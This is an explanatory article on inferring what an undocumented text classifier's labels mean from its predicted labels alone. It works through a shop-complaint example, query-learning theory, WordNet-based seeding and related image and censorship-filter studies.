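# Recovering what a text classifier's labels mean from its predicted labels alone

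## What it means to recover a label's concept from predicted labels

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam, seven emotions, or ratings from one to five. It usually computes a score for every class and outputs the class with the highest score. Most classifiers come with a list that matches class numbers to names, but some don't. Someone who submits a sentence to a classifier without a list gets back only a number, such as 0 or 1, and can't look up what it means. The task is to work out what each number means by submitting texts and observing which number comes back.

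M is the classifier and x is a text. The classifier's output, M(x), is a *hard label*, a single class without the scores behind it. For example, texts that score 0.51 and 0.99 for class 1 both get the label 1. A *label query* consists of one text sent to M and the hard label returned. The *investigator*, a person or a program, can use earlier answers to choose each new text but cannot see inside M.

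For an example, take a classifier that an online shop once trained on its customers' messages and that now sits on a public website without a word of documentation. Label 1 in fact covers late deliveries and refund requests, and label 0 covers the rest. The investigator knows neither of these things and starts with three messages:

- "Where is my parcel? It was due on Monday." M returns 1.
- "Do you sell this jacket in green?" M returns 0.
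- "I want my money back for the broken lamp." M returns 1.

Label 1 can't simply mean "question", since the jacket message is also a question, or "delivery", since the lamp message has nothing to do with delivery. It could still mean complaints, unhappy customers, or any message about an order the customer has already placed.

A label's concept can mean its *learned concept* or its *declared concept*. The learned concept is what the texts that M gives the label have in common, over a stated range of inputs (here, messages that customers send to a shop). The declared concept is the meaning that the developer or the documentation gives the label. The two can differ, since the shop's developer might have called label 1 "urgent" but trained it on messages that happened to be about late parcels and refunds. Label queries provide evidence only about the learned concept, so checking whether it matches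 the declared one requires other evidence.

### Where the problem comes from

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2023) posed the problem for image classifiers in *Finding Meaningful Distributions of ML Black-boxes under Forensic Investigation*. Their investigator has a suspicious model, perhaps in a seized device whose hardware hides how the model works, or behind a remote service. They argued that the same approach suits a model file that anyone can open, because a neural network's raw parameters reveal little about its purpose. They left text for future work.

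*Label Forensics* (Mengyao Du and colleagues, December 2025) is the central work on this problem for text classifiers. Du and colleagues were motivated by the number of text classifiers that circulate on the web without an explanation of their labels, which some developers withhold on purpose. They count more than 106,000 text classifiers on Hugging Face, a public repository of machine learning models, and try their method on one that had no documentation.

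The image and text papers come from the same group at the National University of Singapore. Han Fang and Ee-Chien Chang worked on both, and *Chang Ee-Chien's Home Page* lists Du as an intern from February 2025 to February 2026. Ideas that appear in both lines of work therefore show continuity rather than independent confirmation. *Label Forensics* is also a preprint, and its last line still has dummy dates from the publisher's template (received in 2007, accepted in 2009), which suggests it may not have been through review. Its headline figure, that on average 92.24% of the sampled sentences keep the intended label, comes from the authors' own runs.

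### Embeddings, encoders and decoders

No investigator can try every possible text, so the method uses embeddings to work with whole neighbourhoods of similar texts at once. An *embedding* is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents a text so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings close together. An *encoder* is a program that turns a text x into its embedding, e = Enc(x), and a *decoder* writes a text from an embedding, x = Dec(e). The decoder also accepts embeddings that no existing sentence produced, so an investigator can move a short distance from a known sentence's embedding and decode the result to get a new sentence.

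The usual measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*, which depends on the angle between two embeddings and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The cosine between two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For example, the embeddings (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. One minus the cosine serves as a distance.

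The encoder belongs to the investigator and has no connection with M. M may have learned to separate messages by a feature that the encoder barely captures, such as their length or whether they contain an order number. In that case, messages that are close together in the embedding space can get different labels, and a map of that space gives little information about M.

Besides access to M, Du and colleagues assume that the investigator has four things:

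- an open language model to write sentences and suggest names (they used Qwen-Chat and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct);
- WordNet, a database of English words that runs from general terms down to specific ones;
- an external corpus, meaning a body of text from some other source;
- a *sampler*, which is an encoder and a decoder that together turn a sentence into an embedding, add noise and write a new sentence.

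None of this requires the developer's cooperation, but M must answer many queries, which a remote service might refuse to do.

### The answer as a set of regions

One might expect the method to output a word. Du and colleagues get to words at the end, but the main output for a label y is a set of pairs:

$$D_y=\{(e_1,\alpha_1),(e_2,\alpha_2),\dots,(e_k,\alpha_k)\}$$

Each e_i is the embedding of a *seed*, a text the investigator chose to represent part of the concept. Each α_i is that seed's *sampling radius*, the largest noise level at which a chosen share of the sentences sampled around the seed, say 95%, keep its label. A seed deep inside the region the classifier labels 1 has a larger radius than a seed near the region's border.

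The pairs describe a distribution of sentences. Anyone can sample from it by picking a pair, drawing noise δ from a normal distribution with standard deviation α_i, adding it to e_i and decoding the result, Dec(e_i + δ). If the pair is centred on the parcel message, the output might be "My order still hasn't turned up" or "The package is three days late".

It is useful to find a set of regions before looking for a word, for two reasons. First, label queries can test the regions directly: we can draw a hundred sentences from them, submit the sentences to M and count how many get label 1. Submitting the word "complaints" to M wouldn't show whether it is the right name. Second, a set of regions can represent a concept with separate parts. Messages about late deliveries and refund requests are probably some way apart in the embedding space, with many label 0 messages between them, such as "How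 long does delivery take?" A single centre would have to be in one part or between the two.

Before *Label Forensics* added the radius, the group's image work had already moved from one centre to several. In *Domain Bridge*, Zhang, Fang and Chang (2024) looked for one embedding per class, from which an image generator could produce many pictures of that class. In *Finding Input Data Domains of Image Classification Models with Hard-Label Black-Box Access*, a later paper from 2024, they looked for a small set of embeddings, so the answer became a mixture of several distributions.

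### Precise and general

Du and colleagues want the distribution to be "precise", meaning that M gives the intended label to sentences drawn from it, and "general", meaning that it covers the label's full range. Either aim is easy to meet on its own. Twenty rewordings of the parcel message would be precise but would miss every refund request. A random collection of customer messages would be general, but M might label half of them 0.

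Their objective, number (2) in the preprint, adds the two aims together. With d for the distance between two embeddings, one can write it as

$$\max_{D_y}\;\Pr_{x\sim D_y}\big[M(x)=y\big]\;+\;\lambda\cdot\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}d(e_i,e_j)$$

The quantity on the left is the probability that a sentence from the distribution gets label y. The quantity on the right is the *spread*, the average distance over all pairs of seeds. The investigator chooses the constant λ, which determines how much lost precision a given gain in spread offsets.

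*Domain Bridge* has a similar formula for a single embedding e, with s for the random seed that makes the image generator produce a different picture each time:

$$V(e)=\Pr_s\big[M(\mathrm{Dec}(e;s))=i\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\cos(\mathrm{Enc}(\mathrm{Dec}(e;s)),e)\big]$$

With only one centre there are no pairwise distances to average, so Zhang and colleagues measured generality by generating pictures from e, encoding them again and checking how close the results were to e. The formula penalises narrow descriptions, whose pictures all encode close to e, while those from broad descriptions are more spread out. By their own manual matching of descriptions to class names, a search built on this idea found the right description for 360 of the 365 classes of a scene classifier, compared with 159 for their earlier method of picking from a fixed collection of images. That is a strong result,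 though a scene class like "airport terminal" is a much simpler concept than a label that covers both late deliveries and refund requests.

The invented numbers below illustrate how much λ matters. They are for three possible sets of three seeds for label 1. The set with the stray contains a sentence from a recipe. M has to give every input a label, and it happens to give this one a 1.

| Seeds | Probability of label 1 | Spread | Total, λ = 0.05 | Total, λ = 0.15 | Total, λ = 0.5 |
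|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three on late parcels | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.985 | 0.995 | 1.030 |
| Two on late parcels, one on refunds | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.962 | 1.005 | 1.157 |
| Two on late parcels, one stray | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.932 | 0.995 | 1.217 |

The objective selects the set an investigator would want only when λ is between 0.12 and 0.2. With a smaller λ, it selects three versions of the same complaint, and with a larger λ, it selects the recipe because the recipe is further away. The investigator, who doesn't know the concept, can't tell from the totals which λ is right.

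The exact window depends entirely on the invented numbers, so I would not read too much into it. The underlying problem is real, though, because a distant seed increases spread whether or not it belongs to the concept. It came up early in the work on images, when Zhang and colleagues ranked collections of photographs by how often a classifier labeled them "airplane". Airliners came first with 0.94 and wings second with 0.92, but hammerhead sharks came fourth with 0.74. To address this, they added a term to the objective in that 2023 paper that favors collections close together in a tree of categories, where sharks are far from aircraft. In their later work on input domains, they kept common sense as a requirement alongside the other two and enforced it using a small number of embeddings from a model that links images and text.

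Objective (2) has no such term. The sampler may partly make up for this, since it generates ordinary sentences and so excludes gibberish, but it doesn't exclude a sentence from a recipe, which is also ordinary. The stray seed is one example of a wider limit on what we can determine from label queries.

### What the task is not

Recovering the concept means finding what all the messages that M labels 1 have in common. It differs from explaining one prediction, which means finding what in a given message led M to label it 1, perhaps the word "Monday".

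Copying a model, or *cloning*, means training a second classifier that agrees with M on most inputs. Even a perfect clone of the shop's classifier would return a 1 that nobody can interpret. Cloning first requires suitable inputs, so Zhang and colleagues saw their 2023 method as groundwork for it. They cloned a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The clone reached 45.5% accuracy when trained on a similar-looking public dataset and 72.0% when trained on images their method selected.

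Recovering a label's concept differs from reconstructing training texts, because a good answer may consist entirely of sentences that were not in M's training set. The related technique of *membership inference* tests whether a particular text was in that set.

The most similar technique is *class inversion*, which looks for representative inputs for each class. Zhang and colleagues point out that class inversion and the other techniques need some prior knowledge of the domain, for instance that the inputs are faces. The owner of the unlabelled shop classifier has no such knowledge.

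### The order of the steps

Before sending any text to M, the investigator should know what can and cannot be learned from predicted labels. The investigator then looks for first examples by sending M sentences built around WordNet's words. All the texts that M labels 1 form label 1's *candidate pool*. The sampler writes new sentences around each text in the pool, and the labels M gives those sentences determine the text's radius. Next, the investigator chooses the seeds and measures how reliably the sentences around them keep the label and how much of the label they cover. After these measurements, a language model proposes a phrase for what the seeds have in common, such as "order complaints" or, ideally, the more specific "late deliveries and refunds". Finally, the investigator compares the phrase with the label's true meaning, if it is known.

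## What predicted labels can and cannot reveal

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) describes how a learner can identify an unknown set from a list of candidate sets by making queries. In a *membership query*, the learner picks an item and finds out whether it belongs to the unknown set. Asking a two-label classifier M to label a text is a membership query, where the unknown set is every text that M labels 1 and M's output is the answer. With more than two labels, one query shows whether the text belongs to each label's set, because M gives each text exactly one label.

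Angluin also studied stronger queries, such as the *equivalence query*, in which the learner proposes a whole set and gets back either "yes" or a counterexample. The investigator of the shop's classifier could propose "complaints" and, if that was wrong, receive a message that M labels differently. But M accepts only texts, so it can't answer equivalence queries. Angluin showed that random examples can replace them if the learner accepts a small chance of a small error. If a description disagrees with M on more than a share ε of texts, the chance that q random texts all agree with it is at most (1 − ε)^q. With ε = 0.05, if 59 random customer messages all agree with the description, the investigator can be 95% confident that it is wrong at most 5% of the time. The messages have to be a random sample of what customers write, so messages the investigator made up don't count.

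### Bits per query

Suppose the investigator has a list of N candidate concepts, exactly one of which is right. Each candidate predicts a label for the next text, so k possible labels split the list into at most k groups, and M's label rules out all but one group. A *bit* is the amount of information that halves a list of equally likely candidates. On average, a label with k possible values carries at most log₂(k) bits, which is 1 bit for two labels, 2.32 for ratings from one to five, and 2.81 for seven emotions.

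Telling 1,024 candidates apart with a two-label classifier takes at least 10 queries. Nine answers can form only 2⁹ = 512 different sequences, so at least two candidates would share a sequence, while ten answers can form 1,024. With seven labels, the minimum is four queries, because three answers can form only 7³ = 343 sequences.

Ten queries are enough only if the investigator can always find a text that splits the remaining candidates in half. Freund, Seung and colleagues, in *Information, prediction, and query by committee*, give the expected information from a text when a fraction χ of the remaining candidates, weighted by their probability, would label it 1:

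$$H(\chi)=-\chi\log_2\chi-(1-\chi)\log_2(1-\chi)$$

This is 1 bit when χ is one half. For a text that only one of 1,024 equally likely candidates would label 1, it is about 0.011 bits, because the answer is nearly always 0, which rules out only one candidate. Angluin proved that for some lists of candidates, no query is more informative than this. If each of the 1,024 candidate sets contains a single, different text, finding the right set takes 1,023 queries in the worst case. A label for late deliveries is far from this case because thousands of different messages would reveal it, but a label that M gives only to messages with one particular order number would be close to it.

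Queries that each yield a full bit of information can still fail to bring the error close to zero. Freund and colleagues describe a guessing game in which a number w between 0 and 1 is hidden and each query reveals whether a chosen x is above or below it. Always choosing the midpoint halves the expected error with every query, whereas with m random choices the error shrinks only like 1/m. They then hide two numbers and let the learner choose which one to ask about. A learner who keeps asking about the first number gets a full bit each time, but the error levels off at a fixed amount because the second number is still unknown. In the shop, an investigator could use a hundred queries to find how many days late a parcel must be before M returns 1, and still not know that refund requests exist.

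### Descriptions that fit the same answers

The investigator of the shop's classifier started with three messages, and several descriptions of label 1 fit M's labels for all three. A silly one is "contains the word 'my'", which fits because both messages that M labelled 1 contain that word and the jacket message doesn't. The table shows the label that each of four descriptions predicts for these three messages and two more.

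| Message | Complaints | Orders already placed | Contains "my" | Late deliveries and refund requests | M returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Where is my parcel? It was due on Monday." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Do you sell this jacket in green?" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I want my money back for the broken lamp." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Thanks, my order came a day early." | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Your website keeps crashing." | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

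The first three queries did not distinguish between these four descriptions, because all four predicted the same answers. The fourth query eliminated two descriptions, and the fifth eliminated "complaints".

That still doesn't prove the remaining description right. "Late deliveries, refund requests and questions about gift cards" also fits all five answers, as does any other description that differs from the remaining one only on untried messages. If the shop's customers could send only 100 different messages and the investigator had tried 20 of them, there would be 2⁸⁰ ways to label the other 80, or about 10²⁴, and all of them would fit the known labels equally well, whether or not they made sense.

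A message about gift cards would settle that doubt. But some descriptions agree on every text in the range, so no query from the range can distinguish them. Liartis, Dervakos and colleagues describe such a case in *Searching for explanations of black-box classifiers in the space of semantic queries*. Their method explains a classifier through rules about a fixed set of annotated examples. In their hypothetical case, a classifier uses cough recordings to decide which patients should seek medical advice. If every patient with a sore throat also had a short recording, the method couldn't distinguish the two characteristics.

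An investigator who writes new texts can learn more here. Suppose the shop's web form adds an order number to every late-delivery and refund message and to no others. The investigator can send a refund request without a number directly to M and see whether the label changes. The result is evidence about which feature M uses, though the shop's form would never produce such a message.

The rules an investigator can recover also depend on the language used to express them. Liartis and colleagues give their classifier five patients. It flags the three who have a sore throat together with shortness of breath, a dry cough or a loose cough, but not the two who have only a sore throat or only shortness of breath. The rule "a sore throat and a lung finding" picks out exactly those three. So does "two different findings", but their rule language can't express it because it has no way to require that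 two findings differ. A search in that language would therefore return only the first rule.

### The range of inputs

Let R be the range of inputs under consideration. The texts that belong to label y are then

$$L_y(R)=\{x\in R : M(x)=y\}$$

and they change with R even though M stays the same. Over messages to the shop, label 1 covers late deliveries and refund requests. Over all English text it also covers whatever recipes, poems and football reports happen to land on that side of M's boundary, since M must label everything. Du and colleagues name this as one of the two main difficulties of the task, because it means that random probing gives little insight into what defines a class.

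An image classifier gave its "airplane" label to most pictures of hammerhead sharks and 60% of pictures of alpine mountains. "Airplane" describes that label fairly well over the ten kinds of small photograph the classifier learned from. Over a much wider collection, something like "a pointed shape against a plain background" might fit better, although that is a guess. We can't tell from M's answers which range its developer had in mind. Zhang and colleagues accept this from the outset, reasoning that many drastically different training sets could lead to the same model.

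Even within the right range, a label may cover largely unrelated concepts. M returns 1 for both late parcels and refund requests, so the predicted labels don't show how many concepts label 1 covers, and finding one concept doesn't indicate that there is another. If refund requests make up 2% of the messages labeled 1, a random sample of 50 of those messages will contain no refund requests 36% of the time.

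Once the investigator has found both parts, messages that fit a broader idea but neither part can help show whether that idea connects them. For example, "The lamp is the wrong colour" is a complaint about an order, but it mentions neither lateness nor a refund. If M returns 0 for it and for similar messages, "order complaints" is too broad and the label probably has two separate parts.

### When one label is the default

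Suppose M gives label 0 to nearly all ordinary text. Label 0 is then a *default label*, the one a text gets when it has none of the features that lead to another label. The jacket question, a weather report and a paragraph of tax law all get a 0, and all they have in common is that none of them is about a late parcel or a refund. The correct description of label 0 is "everything else". That description means little until the investigator knows what label 1 covers, so it makes sense to work on the rarer label first.

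Some of the names that Du and colleagues obtained for labels with known meanings seem to result from this problem. Their method produced "brightness, cleanliness" for legitimate messages in a spam filter, "brightness, relaxation" for harmless prompts in a detector of *jailbreaks* (prompts written to get round a chatbot's safety rules), and "responsibility, health" for non-toxic text. None of these names describes what the texts are about, and they are what one would expect from a language model that has to find a theme in unrelated sentences. But this evidence is only suggestive, because the name for the jailbreak label, "fulfillment, prerequisites", is no better, even though that label has a much more specific meaning than its opposite.

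A default label also makes some scores look good for the wrong reason, since almost any sentence keeps it. Which label is the default depends on the range of inputs. In an inbox that receives only complaints, it could well be label 1.

### The cost of a rare label

The opposite problem is a label that hardly ever appears. If a share p of texts gets the label, a random text misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent random texts all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, that probability must be no more than 0.05, so

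$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

With p = 1/1,000 the right-hand side is 2,994.2, and the investigator needs 2,995 texts.

| Share of texts with the label | Texts for a 95% chance of one hit |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

If a label applies to a fraction p of texts, an investigator needs about 3/p random texts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a label that appears once in 1,000 texts, 1,000 queries give only a 63% chance, and collecting twenty examples takes about 20,000 queries on average. Only ten well-chosen queries could separate 1,024 candidate meanings, but an investigator can hardly draw up the candidates or choose the texts without some examples of the label.

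A label may exist even if a long run of texts never receives it. After 2,995 such texts, the investigator can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in 1,000 texts from the same source get the label. If M returns only numbers and never returned a 2, the investigator might not notice that it has a third label.

The calculation also assumes independent texts from a source in which the label appears once in 1,000 texts. A language model that writes 3,000 sentences from similar prompts tends to repeat itself, so those sentences provide less information than 3,000 independent draws. If the model never writes about the label's subject, p is zero for that source and no number of queries will help. Du and colleagues had a similar problem with the jailbreak label. Their first pass through WordNet produced too few examples, and because their language model tended not to write harmful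 text, they added harmful sentences from elsewhere. For a rare label, using a better source of text usually helps more than making more queries.

### Queries that mean nothing

So far the investigator has had sensible texts to send, but early work on membership queries showed that a program that makes up its own examples may not produce sensible ones. Angluin had already foreseen that a system might struggle to produce a simulated X-ray with exactly the features it wants to ask about. Eric Baum and Kevin Lang ran into this kind of problem in *Query Learning Can Work Poorly when a Human Oracle Is Used* (1992), in which a neural network learned to classify handwritten characters by generating images and asking a person to label them. According to Ko's seminar slides, *Active Learning* (2016), the images contained no recognisable symbols, only artificial hybrids of characters. A shape halfway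 between two characters is neither one, so a person can't say which it is.

In label forensics, a classifier instead does the labelling and a person has to interpret the result, which makes the problem harder to notice. Baum and Lang's annotators could see that the question was meaningless, but M will label a hybrid just as it labels a real message, and the investigator may then add the hybrid to the candidate pool as an example of label 1.

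Fluent generated text solves part of this problem. The investigator can understand a sentence like "The package is three days late" and compare it with others that got the same label, which wouldn't be possible with random characters. But a fluent sentence can still be irrelevant, like the stray recipe, or mix two meanings. "I might want my money back if the green jacket is late" falls between a question about products and a refund request, so its label is weak evidence about either.

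Text has a further complication that images lack. *Active Learning via Membership Query Synthesis for Semi-supervised Sentence Classification* notes that features do not map directly back to sentences. An investigator can pick the point halfway between two embeddings, but a decoder must then write a sentence for it, and that sentence may lie closer to one embedding than the other. M labels the sentence, so the label may not hold for the point the investigator picked.

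### What has to be true for recovery to work

Recovery therefore depends on assumptions that can't come from the labels. The most basic is a stated range of inputs, preferably with a sample of real texts from it. The sample matters because, as Freund and colleagues explain, random examples carry information about which inputs will occur as well as about their labels, while constructed examples carry information only about labels. An investigator with only constructed messages can learn that M gives refund requests a 1, but not whether they make up half of the messages labeled 1 or a fiftieth.

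The true concept also has to be among the descriptions the investigator can consider, and M has to return the same label every time for the same text. Freund and colleagues assume both for their results, and they call the assumption that the rule is learnable and free of noise their main unrealistic one. Most classifiers do return the same label each time. It is much less safe to assume that the true concept is among the descriptions considered, because a classifier may have learned a pattern that no short English phrase describes.

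Texts with similar meanings must also usually get the same label, or every sentence would need its own query. This doesn't have to hold everywhere. In *Learning with Unreliable Boundary Queries*, Blum, Chalasani and colleagues (1997) studied learners who may get wrong answers to queries near a concept's boundary. They proved that certain simple kinds of concept remain learnable, and they are hopeful more generally because typical examples don't come from the fuzzy region. If most real messages to the shop are plainly about a refund or plainly not, M's erratic behaviour on the hybrids does little harm.

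Finally, the investigator needs a reason to prefer one description over the many others that fit. Besides common sense, Zhang and colleagues rely on generality. If a model responds to photographs of one person's face, for example, they consider "human faces" a more likely domain than "faces of person A". This is a reasonable assumption about how people build classifiers, and without some assumption of this kind, the investigator would have no reason to prefer any of the 2⁸⁰ labellings in the earlier example. But it is least reliable when the developer had an unusual purpose and left out the documentation to hide it.

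## Collecting the first texts for each label

An investigator who knows nothing about a label has to start with texts on every subject, and one source of subjects is a dictionary such as WordNet. It groups English words into sets of synonyms, one for each concept (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, *Introduction to WordNet*, 1993). Its hierarchy places every noun under "entity", with "gym shoe", for example, below "footwear".

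Du and colleagues go down this hierarchy *breadth-first*, meaning that they visit every word on one level before any word on the next. They put each word w into a fixed prompt π(w), and a language model G writes a sentence in response. M labels the sentence, which then joins the candidate pool of whichever label M returned. Their equation (3) defines the pool for label y:

$$A_y=\{x\sim G(\pi(w))\;\mid\;w\in W,\;M(x)=y\}$$

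W is the set of words from WordNet, and x ∼ G(π(w)) means that x is one of many sentences G could have written for w. Since M gives every text a label, a single walk fills the pools of all the labels at once. Here are four invented steps of such a walk for the shop's classifier:

| Word | Sentence the language model writes | M returns |
|---|---|---|
| entity | "The company is a separate legal entity." | 0 |
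| footwear | "She left her footwear by the door." | 0 |
| package | "The package arrived two weeks late." | 1 |
| refund | "The store offers refunds within thirty days." | 0 |

The walk reached the word "refund" but still missed the refund requests, because nobody in the sentence asks for a refund. An investigator might wrongly conclude that label 1 has nothing to do with refunds.

The six sentences that Du and colleagues print for the undocumented classifier from Hugging Face suggest that this is a real danger. All are third-person statements, about things like a company's policy, a poet's language and a cooked meal. That probably did little harm in their case, since the classifier seems to separate negative from positive text and a statement about anything can be either. But customer messages, spam and jailbreak prompts usually contain a request addressed to someone, and sentences written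 to illustrate dictionary words rarely do.

The order of the walk also matters if the number of queries to M is limited. If every word had five more specific words directly below it, the top five levels would hold 781 words and the sixth level 3,125. With 1,000 queries, an investigator working level by level would finish the top five levels and 7% of the sixth. WordNet's noun hierarchy has up to fifteen levels, so a walk that stopped there would cover mostly abstract words.

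The procedure visits each word once for each of its meanings, regardless of how often the word is used, so it treats "refund" the same way as a word that no customer has ever typed.

### When a label gets too few texts

For most labels, Du and colleagues found the walk sufficient. For labels with too few texts, such as the jailbreak label, they expand the pool in three ways:

- **Related words.** They take the WordNet word behind a text in the pool, follow links such as "similar to" and "also see" to other words, and have G write sentences for those.
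- **Paraphrases.** G rewords each text in the pool.
- **An external corpus.** They send M a collection of harmful sentences from elsewhere.

In each case, a new text joins the pool only if M gives it the intended label.

The related words help less with some concepts than with others. According to *WNINPUT*, the manual page for WordNet's source files, only adjectives have "similar to" links, and only verbs and adjectives have "also see" links, so a noun such as "refund" has neither. Du and colleagues mention these two links as examples, so they may have followed others too.

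The links make up for a gap in the walk, which goes from general to specific and so doesn't reach adjectives directly. Princeton University's *Information in WordNet* compares a group of adjectives to a wheel, with a central word as the hub and similar words as the spokes. Two of the six printed sentences contain "cryptical" and "ingratiatory", which a language model would be unlikely to choose unprompted, so these adjectives probably came from the "similar to" links.

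Paraphrases add wording but few new subjects. A reworded complaint about a late parcel is still about a late parcel.

The external corpus poses a more serious problem. Adding harmful sentences makes sense if the label covers harmful text. Du and colleagues knew that it did, because they were testing a jailbreak detector with known labels. An investigator with an unknown classifier would have to guess, and the guess affects the result. Suppose the walk finds only 20 texts for the shop's label 1, and the investigator adds 5,000 harmful sentences. If M returns 1 for 3% of them, perhaps because threats read a little like angry complaints, the pool gains 150 texts and becomes 88% harmful sentences. Someone reading it would conclude that label 1 means threats.

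Harmful sentences also differ from jailbreak prompts, which may not contain a harmful word, and even a plainly harmful sentence needn't be addressed to a chatbot. The jailbreak pool could therefore consist largely of sentences that the detector flags by mistake. Du and colleagues don't report the size of any pool or how many texts came from each source, so readers can't judge how much this happened.

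### Scoring a ready-made collection

For image classifiers, Zhang and colleagues didn't need to generate anything in their 2023 method. They used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that form the leaves of a tree, with broader categories such as "plant" further up. For each label i of the classifier, the method has four steps:

1. Send M photographs from every leaf, along with shifted, rotated and slightly noisy copies. The leaf's score is the share that M labels i.
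2. Keep the leaves that score above a threshold, and measure how far apart they are in the tree. The closeness of two leaves is one divided by the number of steps on the shortest path between them.
3. Group leaves that are near each other, and choose the group with the highest score.
4. From that group, keep only the photographs that M labels i.

The threshold alone can't remove false matches like "hammerhead shark", which scored 0.74 for the "airplane" label. A threshold of 0.8 would have removed it and kept "warplane", which scored 0.84, but an investigator couldn't have known to choose 0.8. For the same classifier's "frog" label, the best leaf was "bullfrog", a correct match that also scored 0.74, so no single threshold can separate it from the shark.

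The tree can separate the shark from the other words. Suppose "airliner", "wing" and "warplane" are four steps from one another and the shark is sixteen steps from each (these distances are invented). The average closeness is 0.25 without the shark and 0.16 with it. The method actually returned the group "airliner, wing, warplane, military plane", with a score of 0.90.

The tree also raised the accuracy of the clone that Zhang and colleagues trained on the selected images, from 63.0% when they selected images by score alone to 72.0%. The effect varied by label. Accuracy on "truck" rose from 38.7% to 79.8%, while accuracy on "airplane" fell from 78.9% to 76.6%.

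The highest-scoring leaf for "truck" was "entertainment center", with 0.96, ahead of "forklift" with 0.90, probably because trucks and entertainment centers are both boxy. Since the method chooses the group with the highest score, a single false match that scores this well can be enough to decide the choice. In *Domain Bridge*, Zhang and colleagues reported that the older method did return "entertainment center" for this label. Photographs of entertainment centers seem unlikely to have taught a clone to recognise four trucks in five, so the two papers may have used different settings.

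False matches can also rank above the right answer when it is in the collection. Zhang and colleagues trained another classifier on ten ImageNet classes, including grey whales. The top two leaves for its grey whale label were "dugong", with 0.94, and "tiger shark", with 0.90.

A search of a fixed collection is also limited to what the collection contains. In principle, the method reports "not found" if nothing suitable is there, but it often returns the closest match instead. For the scene class "airport terminal", it returned "church". The later search with generated images correctly identified this class and many others that the first search got wrong.

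Zhang and colleagues worked around this limit in one case by adding data. They tested an undocumented classifier with three labels, and the method matched all three to the same "plant" category, which contained only daisies and an orchid called yellow lady's slipper. They then tried a collection of flower photographs, which scored 0.36 on average, and a collection of leaf photographs, which scored 0.83, with the highest score for a tree from the bean family. They concluded that the classifier might sort leaves that look like bean leaves. This is a reasonable inference from the scores, but the model's public name contains the word "beans", so the test was not really blind.

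A developer could also deliberately mislead the search. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten digits, adding 500 photographs from an unrelated class to the training images for each digit. The classifier still recognised 99.2% of digits correctly, but for the digit 0 their method returned "wing, airliner, warplane and airship", with a score of 0.745. The shop's developer could similarly hide the meaning of label 1 by adding a few hundred sentences about aircraft to that label's training texts.

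Zhang and colleagues expected their method to work on any text collection with a similar tree. Du and colleagues have such a tree in WordNet, but in equation (3) they use it only to choose words and don't check whether the words behind a pool belong together. Such a check would probably remove the stray recipe from label 1's pool, but it might also remove the refund requests. "Delivery" and "refund" could easily fall into separate groups, and if the method kept only the higher-scoring group, it would lose half of label 1's meaning along with the recipe.

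### An early search through related words

Censorship researchers had to decide what to send to an unknown text filter long before either line of work. China's Great Firewall breaks a connection when a web request contains a blacklisted term, so a sender learns only whether each term gets through. In *ConceptDoppler*, Crandall, Zinn and colleagues (2007) looked for blacklisted terms by testing words related to subjects they suspected were sensitive. The filter matched strings of characters and had no trained model, so it only distantly resembles M, but their results include a comparison with random words, which Du and colleagues don't provide.

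They used *latent semantic analysis*, an older kind of embedding that places terms close together if they tend to occur in similar documents. The documents were 94,863 Chinese Wikipedia articles, and the terms were the 942,033 different link texts in those articles. They chose twelve starting concepts, including "Red Terror", "Election" and "Tsunami", and tested the 2,500 terms nearest to each. As a control, they tested 2,500 random terms.

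Of the paper's 122 blocked terms, 118 came from the neighbour lists and four from the random control. The number of blocked terms in a neighbour list varied greatly with its starting term. The list around "Epoch Times", a newspaper, contained 37, while the lists around "Taiwan" and "Tsunami" contained three each, fewer than the random list. The list around Li Hongzhi, the founder of the banned Falun Gong movement, contained none. The neighbour lists averaged about 13 blocked terms, counting a term once for each list it appears on. This is a little over three times the random yield, which is useful but well short of the improvement "by orders of magnitude" that Crandall and colleagues hoped for.

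The number of blocked terms found also depended on the measure of closeness. Replacing the cosine with an unnormalised product raised the count from zero to eight in the list around Li Hongzhi, but lowered it from six to zero around "Germany" and from seven to zero around "World War II".

The random control also gives a rough estimate of how many blocked terms the search missed. Four blocked terms in 2,500 suggest about 1,500 in the whole collection, with a 95% range from roughly 400 to 3,900. Even at the low end, the twelve neighbour lists contained less than a third of them. Only one of the four random finds was also on a neighbour list, which also suggests that the search missed most blocked terms, though four is a very small sample.

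Some of the missing terms had little to do with any sensitive subject. The filter blocked "Nordrhein-Westfalen", the name of a German state, because the two Chinese characters for "falen" were enough to trigger it, perhaps to catch alternative spellings of Falun Gong. This term happened to be on the "Germany" list, at number 1,129, but a search by meaning will generally miss a rule about spelling or a classifier's response to order numbers.

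*Topics of Controversy* (Weinberg, Sharif and colleagues, 2017) calls the choice of what to test a crucial but often neglected part of censorship experiments. The same applies to label forensics, because the pool of candidate texts limits everything the investigator can do later.

### How refund requests go missing

In the shop, suppose the walk gives label 1 a pool of nine texts, all about late parcels. The investigator writes several paraphrases of each text, and M returns 1 for five of them. Adding those five per text brings the pool to 54 texts, and a second round brings it to 324. The pool is now 36 times its original size but still contains no refund requests. If one of ten original texts had been a refund request, the same procedure would keep refunds at a tenth of the pool, whatever their share of real messages.

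An investigator who chooses new queries based on earlier answers can make this worse. Suppose eight of ten sentences about deliveries get label 1, but only one of ten about payments does, because the language model wrote statements such as "The store offers refunds within thirty days." If the investigator then sends the next hundred queries about deliveries because that topic got more hits, those queries will be ever smaller variations on late parcels. The investigator will never send "I want my money back", which would have got label 1 immediately.

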